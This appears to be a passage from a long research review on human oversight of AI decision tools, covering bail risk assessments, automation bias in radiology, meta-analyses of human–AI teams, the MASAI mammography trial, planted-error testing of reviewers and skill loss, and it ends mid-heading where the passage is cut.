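
Bail judges who decide from a report in a few minutes are poorly placed to make good exceptions, and so are hiring managers, who never see how rejected applicants would have done. Medical training doesn't guarantee good exceptions either. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which many doctors who departed from the guidelines made decisions no better than random ones. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. Members of the same profession may therefore make good exceptions to one guideline and bad ones to another.

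### What an organisation can learn from its overrides

An organisation that uses decision support can check whether its staff's overrides help if it records the system's recommendation, the final decision, the reason for any override and, where possible, the outcome. It can learn very little from the number of overrides alone, since the better and weaker bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates.

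Suppose a hospital reviews 100 overrides and later tests show that the doctor was right in 40 and the system in 60. The hospital would have done better without them. But the reasons may be more useful than the total:

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Doctor right | System right | Net effect on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact in the patient's history | 30 | 24 | 6 | +18 |
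| A general impression of the image | 70 | 16 | 54 | −38 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 |

If the hospital banned overrides, it would lose the 18 extra correct decisions that came from the patients' histories. It could instead ask doctors to get a second opinion before they override the system on a general impression.

This calculation works only when the hospital finds out who was right, whatever the doctor decided. In bail, the fair comparison is between defendants released against the algorithm's advice and those the algorithm would have released in their place. Defendants released against the advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or face a new arrest than low-risk defendants released in line with it. This gap doesn't show that the judges chose badly, because even a judge who picked out the safest of the high-risk defendants would probably get a similar result.

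Organisations can make that comparison if they assign similar cases to staff at random, as the bail court more or less did. A firm could also randomly choose a few applicants whom a manager wanted to reject on a hunch, hire them, and see how they do. A child-welfare agency can't leave possibly endangered children at home as an experiment, but it could have a second worker assess a sample of the same calls without seeing the score or the first worker's decision.

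Even with good records, an organisation may not be able to tell which individuals make the best decisions. Although the bail judges handled about 600 cases each on average, Angelova and colleagues found most of the individual estimates too imprecise to rate a judge reliably. An organisation with fewer cases per person would do better to compare reasons for overriding than to rank its staff.

Agreement with the system can also be misleading. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not others. For borderline defendants, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. One explanation is that the recommendation makes leniency less risky for the judge, who can point to it if something goes wrong. So a judge who follows the recommendation may have been persuaded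 by it, or may already have wanted to release the defendant but feared being blamed. Asking staff to record their own view before they see the recommendation would help distinguish these cases.

Finally, override records measure the value of judgement only when everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome. In the bail study, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so their decisions were unusually easy to score. Sentencing judges may also consider punishment and remorse. If a judge gives a shorter sentence than a risk tool recommends and the offender commits another crime, the tool's prediction was right, but the sentence may still have been just.

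## Does a human reviewer catch the system's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's errors, but they also change outputs that were right, and these new mistakes can outnumber the ones they correct. In a hypothetical example, a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer checks every case, corrects 20 of the errors (40%) and wrongly overturns about 28 of the 950 correct outputs (3%). The total number of errors rises from 50 to about 58.

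Review reduces the number of errors only when

error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs overturned

At a 5% error rate, correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to one, so a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. The reviewer in the example is about 13 times as likely. The more accurate the system, the harder it is to improve its results through review. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer would have to be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong output, and the reviewer in the example would correct four errors and introduce about 30.

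When one kind of error does more harm than the other, each side of the condition has to be multiplied by the harm from an error on that side. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are scans that software has tagged as normal, and 50 of them show cancer. The reviewer finds 20 of the cancers and recalls about 28 healthy women, which is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Most people would readily agree that it is. But if the system identifies patients who are too ill to go home, a reviewer who overturns a correct output discharges someone who needs care, while one who corrects an error spares a healthy patient a night in hospital. To be worthwhile, that reviewer would have to correct far more errors than they introduce.

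### Better than the person, worse than the machine

On average, people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than the better of people or AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations. The combination scored −0.23 against the better of people or AI alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and +0.64 against people alone.

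One of the experiments shows how both results can be true. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and some saw an AI system's prediction before they decided. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. A company selling this system could truthfully claim that it improved human accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the system was 4 points more accurate on its own than with a person making the final decision.

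When the same researchers asked participants to identify birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. More widely, the combination on average outdid both when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, human review works worst when the AI does the job better than an organisation's staff, which is also when the organisation has most reason to buy it.

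The average hides large differences between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. The standard is also a little harsh, because researchers choose the better performer after seeing results that can be partly due to luck, whereas an organisation has to choose in advance. Where the law requires a person to decide, the useful comparison may be with that person working alone.

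The studies in this meta-analysis end in June 2023, before most research on language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since combined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

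*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first meta-analysis was too pessimistic because few of its experiments gave participants a chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its output, but no experiment had varied feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. Many real reviewers, including bail judges, don't get full feedback either, so experiments without it may closely resemble some workplaces.

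Medical research can look more encouraging because it often tests whether AI helps clinicians, which is easier to show than whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of clinicians reading scans with and without AI. With AI, clinicians found 79% of cancers instead of 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of patients without cancer instead of 82%, though the overall improvement was not statistically significant. This comparison can't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI.

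### When the suggestion is wrong

Average results also don't show what reviewers do when the system is wrong, which is when they are needed. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

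| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. They had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Thomas Dratsch, who led the study, was surprised that the AI's suggestions affected them at all.

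The radiologists also departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. If the rates in the table held across the last 40 mammograms, the very experienced radiologists would have got 28 or 29 right, compared with 28 for the simulated AI, and the other groups about 25 or 26. However, radiologists often disagree by one category, and not every such disagreement changes a patient's care.

In the experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were false, a higher error rate than a good commercial system would have. The radiologists did no readings without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 cases they would have got right unaided. The 45.5% for the most experienced group is a rough estimate because the group had only five people.

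*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a bigger advantage for experience. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which flagged harmless features as possible aneurysms. On scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time either way. But each group made only 30 such readings with the AI, and a false mark gives the reader something specific to check and dismiss, whereas an aneurysm the AI misses has no mark to prompt a check.

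### A randomised trial in a bail court

Judges in a Wisconsin court made no fewer mistakes when they saw a risk assessment, but they did better than the assessment would have done alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 first hearings in Dane County, where a judge either releases a defendant on a signature or demands cash bail. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

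The judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court, or by demanding cash from someone who would have turned up without it. The selective labels problem hides the second error, but random assignment means the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would turn up if released on a signature. If the judge releases ten more of these people in one group, the judge must have demanded cash unnecessarily from ten fewer in that group. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in total errors between the groups without knowing either total.

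The difference was close to zero. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the assessment and about 75% with it, so the judge gave it some weight. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, at least for missed hearings and violent crime, mainly because it would have meant demanding cash from more people who didn't need that incentive. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions less accurate.

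This result may differ from the New York research, in which an algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did, because the New York study compared judges and the algorithm at equal release rates, while the Wisconsin recommendation was stricter than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see the assessment, the recommendation would have been cash bail about 37% of the time, and the judge required it 25% of the time. The recommendation may have done worse because somebody set a strict cut-off, even if the scores behind it ranked defendants well. Ben-Michael and colleagues also counted both kinds of error equally in their main comparison, which a county more worried about violence might not do.

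### Doctors and language models

Earlier trials found almost no benefit from giving doctors a language model, and later ones found a clear benefit, but doctors using a model still haven't outperformed the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

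One possible reason was that the doctors didn't know how to question the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 that structured the exchange for them. It made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and commented on where the two disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who wrote their own answers first averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards.

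The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Neither group of doctors scored significantly differently from the AI, so the trial gives no evidence that their review improved on the AI's answers. The AI did correct the doctors, however. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

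Even the AI's opinion may not have been fully independent. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging by the transcripts, it sometimes seems to have used those answers anyway. Agreement from such a system may therefore be weaker confirmation than a doctor assumes.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the model gave biased output, much of the benefit disappeared. The less experienced doctors who benefit from a model's advice may therefore also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

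Most of these trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that appeared while doctors were still talking to simulated patients, and also reports a sign of overreliance. A doctor who sees suggestions this early may never form an unaided opinion to compare with the machine's. A wrong suggestion could also lead the doctor to skip the questions that would have exposed it.

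### Why reviewers miss errors

A suggestion can change how a reviewer looks at the evidence. Psychologists call the pull of an initial value or answer anchoring. In a mammography study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly passed the image. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of the readers who missed a cancer had probably never examined it properly, rather than studying it and then deferring to the software.

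A system's good record makes people less watchful. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, describe research in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's study would have had this effect. It is reasonable to trust a system that is usually right, but a reviewer can't tell from its record which cases it has got wrong.

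Time pressure strengthens anchoring, according to other research that Beck and colleagues cite. Checking an output properly can take as long as doing the work from scratch, especially when the reviewer has to reread a whole file. An employer who bought the system to save time has a reason to give reviewers less time than a proper check takes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

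Even a little extra work can discourage corrections. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they accepted more wrong figures as a result. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The study used a short online task, but a doctor who has to justify every override in writing faces a similar incentive to click "accept".

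Rare errors are harder to notice, and attempts to correct them are less likely to do more good than harm. People searching for something that seldom appears tend to miss it more often when it does, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. If the reviewer then starts approving everything without reading it, nearly all the approvals will still be correct, so neither the reviewer nor a manager may notice that the checking has stopped.

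Experiments seldom reproduce these conditions, because waiting for rare errors would take too many cases. In Dratsch's experiment, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the effect of unusually frequent cancers using mammograms from a group in which half the women had the disease, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Reviewers in a clinic may therefore miss a larger share of errors than those in a laboratory, though they may also take more care when a real patient depends on the answer.

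Too much trust only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. The chest radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight on average, while the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed many wrong suggestions. Both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad. Just telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs.

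### When people reject a correct output

In an experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, cadets were less likely than other young people to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

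In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the AI as thoroughly tested as when they said testing was still under way. The description made little difference to the public.

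The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate how often this happened. The number of trials roughly equals the total number of easier rounds in which participants received AI advice, so the count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

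The comparison also doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Cadets were more often male and got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, although the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences. The cadets were students who had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, so the experiment can't show how experienced officers would behave in combat. It also didn't test whether people notice a threat when the system gives no warning, because every participant who could change an answer had received advice.

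Rejecting correct output can be as deadly as accepting an error. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, who had the authority to overrule the system, were under extreme stress and replaced its identification with their own mistaken one.

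## What makes human oversight work better?

Dividing cases between people and software has the strongest evidence of any way to improve human oversight, because a large randomised trial has tested it in breast screening. Most other remedies are based on laboratory experiments or plausible ideas about why reviewers fail.

### What an overseer needs

The crew of the Vincennes had the authority to overrule their system, but that was not enough. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system. First, they need the power to change the outcome, which they lack if the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores objections by default. Second, they need to know enough to see that something is going wrong and what would prevent it. Third, they need self-control, which they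 can lose if they are exhausted or the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention. Finally, they have to want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the first three and use them to overturn high rankings for applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues think power, knowledge and self-control are also necessary for a person to be morally responsible for an outcome. On their view, a hospital can't fairly blame reviewers for the errors they miss if it denies them any of the three. Power and knowledge may also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Reviewers whose objections never change anything might also stop trying to understand the cases, although the experiment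 didn't measure effort.

Gaube and colleagues developed these conditions into a framework after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. For monitoring, they ask whether the overseer has the right information, can notice the important parts and can interpret them correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer can act and whether any available action would help in time. They also divide oversight into three layers, because a radiologist who corrects individual reports can't see a decline in accuracy that shows up only across thousands of patients. Developers have to watch for such declines, and compliance officers have to check that the organisation meets its legal duties.

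The framework includes a template for writing down who does what. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. Filling in the template can find gaps in a plan, but they did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

An organisation also cannot tell from a checklist whether its overseers know enough. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were qualified, could see the mammogram and were free to reject the suggestions they were given, yet most of them followed wrong ones. Sterz and colleagues define sufficient knowledge of the situation as knowing enough to achieve one's aims, so they would say the radiologists lacked it. That may be correct, but an employer would find out only by testing the radiologists.

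### Dividing the cases

A reviewer who checks every output spends most of their time on correct ones. An organisation can instead use the system to decide how much human attention each case gets. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this on nearly 106,000 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

Half the women, chosen at random, had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each examination. For the other half, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software also marked suspicious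 areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were told to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The table combines those results with the latest ones, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

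| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

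Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. That result is better than those of most experiments on human review.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some of the publicity suggested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

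Sensitivity rose partly because radiologists found more cancers at screening, which raises sensitivity even if interval cancers don't fall. The rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, but 76 more cancers found at screening. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This suggests the software was not mainly finding harmless disease.

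MASAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from assigning readers by risk, from the marks, or from the instruction to recall the women with the highest risk scores. Nearly all of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, so staff in another programme might do worse. The radiologists could also see each risk score from the start, and a low score may have made some of them look less carefully, even if the group's results improved overall.

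*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which divided the work differently. One radiologist plus the software found 1.04 times as many cancers as the standard two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the software alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The trial also used the software as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the software's results, and an examination it scored high enough went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. This keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the software but does not reduce the number they have to do.

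Software can also narrow the choices instead of selecting the cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of possible answers containing the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system decides. If it has several, a person picks from them. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set, but this restriction also prevents them from correcting the system when the right answer is missing.

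Any such division gives some cases less human attention, and somebody has to choose the cut-off and be accountable for it. The best division also depends on the task. In Agarwal's calculations for chest X-rays, radiologists and AI mostly worked separately, whereas MASAI's radiologists saw the software's scores throughout.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Sterz and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's output only after they have decided for themselves, or at least after they have thought about the case for a while, so that they don't anchor on its answer. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, also considers this one of the more promising ideas, because experiments have found that it can improve the decisions people make with algorithms.

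Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always help. In Everett's trial, doctors who answered before consulting the AI did slightly worse than those who saw its opinion first. The AI was better than the doctors at those cases, so being drawn towards its answers did them little harm. Deciding first protects people against a wrong suggestion, but committing to an answer may also make them slower to accept a right one. The method should be most useful where the person has information or skill that the system lacks.

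Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer also takes time, since they have to do the whole task and then compare answers. Sterz and colleagues note that people are less accepting of systems that make them think first. Employers who bought the software to save work may not like it either. MASAI reduced the workload while keeping the marks hidden at first, but only because most examinations no longer had a second reader.

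### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers often add explanations so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning, and confidence scores so that reviewers know which outputs to check. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither led people working with AI to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), another version of the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, reports separate results for experiments that gave explanations but never told participants the right answers. In those experiments, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11).

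One possible reason is that an explanation makes a wrong output more convincing. A mark on a scan shows what the software reacted to, and a reviewer may take it as evidence that something is there. In the aneurysm study, false marks on harmless features had this effect on inexperienced readers. Gaube and colleagues also cite an experiment in personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice. Berger's averages are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because people might also have used the explanations as reasons to reject correct outputs.

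An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it against something else. A judge who is told that a defendant is high risk because of three missed hearings can check the court record, and may find that the number is wrong. But when a tool marks a coloured patch on an X-ray, the radiologist can only check it against the same image.

Confidence scores help only if reviewers use them well and the scores are accurate, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. In Agarwal's study, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when its predictions were uncertain. It may be better to use confidence to decide which cases go to a person, as conformal prediction does, than to display it and rely on a busy reviewer to adjust.

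### Feedback and training

The experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed typically had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, which left people little time to learn when to trust the system. When participants received both explanations and feedback on the right answers, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanation.

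Three of the studies had data for each case, so Berger and colleagues could see how behaviour changed. Participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This would make them more accurate on average, but it doesn't show that they got better at catching the AI's mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who practised on a system's errors during training became better at recognising them later. Green is more sceptical and points to evidence that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

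In many jobs, people learn the right answer late or never. The MASAI trial needed at least two years of follow-up to count its interval cancers, and by then a radiologist would have forgotten the scan. Hospitals can avoid the delay by having staff practise on old cases with known outcomes. But someone has to collect those cases and update them when the software changes, because a new version may make different mistakes.

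### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test. A hospital could put an old scan with a known cancer, falsely tagged "normal", into a radiologist's worklist. A benefits office could plant a file in which the system had used the wrong income.

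The catch rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers find. It means little unless the organisation also measures how often reviewers overturn correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. With both figures and the system's error rate, the organisation can work out whether review removes more errors than it adds.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors (60%), their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. An organisation would do better to report a rate for the whole team than to judge individuals on a handful of cases. A low team rate may reflect reviewers' time and tools more than their effort.

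Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which should help people stay alert. But they take up reviewers' time, and the organisation has to make sure none affects a real patient or claimant. They also have to resemble the system's real mistakes, because if staff learn to recognise the fakes, the measured catch rate will overstate how many real mistakes they catch.

Airport screening is an easier case than most professional work because everyone agrees whether a bag contains a gun. A court can't plant a wrong sentence in a judge's caseload if reasonable judges disagree about the right one, but it could plant factual errors, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into something testable.

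### Staff, time and protection

A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each case can review 1,000 cases in just over four hours. At three minutes each, the same work takes 50 hours, or about a day for seven people. Organisations that promise careful review of every output therefore have to pay for the extra hours or review fewer outputs.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer where they thought the AI was too generous. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI worked, and a sense that they were contributing something.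 The workshops did not measure how many wrong marks each approach caught, and a reviewer who looks only where they expect mistakes will miss the unexpected ones.

Incentives can undermine oversight even when there are plenty of staff. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. These tasks conflict if the manager can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Giving the second task to someone else would remove the conflict but add another salary.

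Having to justify overrides can discourage them, as Sterz and colleagues also warn. In Allegheny County, overrides have required written reasons and a supervisor's approval, and Green lists this requirement among the practices researchers still need to evaluate. An employer could even out the burden by also asking workers to justify a random sample of acceptances. It could also promise not to punish a reasonable override that turns out badly. Otherwise workers have to take the blame alone for a mistaken override, when they could have blamed the system for a mistake made by following it.

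### Proving that oversight works first

Green argues that governments should stop assuming that human oversight works. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's errors without evidence that they could. In his view, this does more harm than leaving a gap in protection, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but told critics it was just a "second opinion" for staff to review. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who failed to catch the error.

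He proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be unacceptable however accurate the system is or however well people supervise it. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision that needs little discretion could be largely automated if the algorithm is trustworthy, but people should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

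If people and the algorithm would work together, the agency would have to test the combination before using it. Green suggests testing it with laypeople in online experiments first, then with professionals in a laboratory, and monitoring the results after adoption. The agency would publish its case and need approval from the public or an elected body. He gives the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

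Requiring all this could delay systems that would help people. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, but its full detection results came out in February 2025 and its interval cancer results almost a year later. A programme that waited for these results would have missed about 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the meantime, if its results had matched the trial's. The software might also be out of date by the time the evidence was complete.

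Green replies, in part, that early tests can be quick and cheap, and that the requirement would apply only to high-stakes decisions. An online experiment with laypeople can reveal an obvious problem, such as a screen that nobody understands, but it can't show how a tired radiologist will behave when only a few scans in a thousand contain a cancer. That evidence takes longer to gather, and public approval may take longer still.

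A trial can reduce the harm caused by waiting for evidence. In MASAI, half the women had AI-supported screening while researchers were still finding out whether it worked, and an early safety analysis of the first 80,000 participants checked that detection had not fallen. An agency could likewise introduce a system for randomly chosen cases once preliminary tests suggested it was safe.

Green also treats human decision-making as the default when evidence is missing, even though most agencies have never tested how well their staff decide. Bail judges in New York released many of the defendants most likely to miss court, and no one had to prove the judges were accurate before they started work. An agency that tests its staff with and without the algorithm would find out whether leaving decisions to staff alone is safer.

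## Do professionals lose skill when AI does part of the judging?

Experienced professionals may get worse at working unaided once they use AI regularly, but the direct evidence comes mainly from one procedure, colonoscopy, and is inconsistent. A Polish study found a marked fall in what doctors detected without AI, while studies in Norway and Japan found none. Researchers know even less about trainees, who may never acquire the skill.

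### Why people who supervise machines need practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic argument about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which usually include taking over when the automation fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use. A practised operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while one who has only been watching may overshoot and then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own correction. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had little recent practice.

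Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to respond quickly to a failure doesn't have that time.

The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would not have the same skills. One remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Another was practice on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would hardly ever have to step in.

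This argument applies most directly when AI takes whole cases away from a professional. A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still performs the whole examination, so any loss of skill probably has more to do with attention than with lack of practice.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

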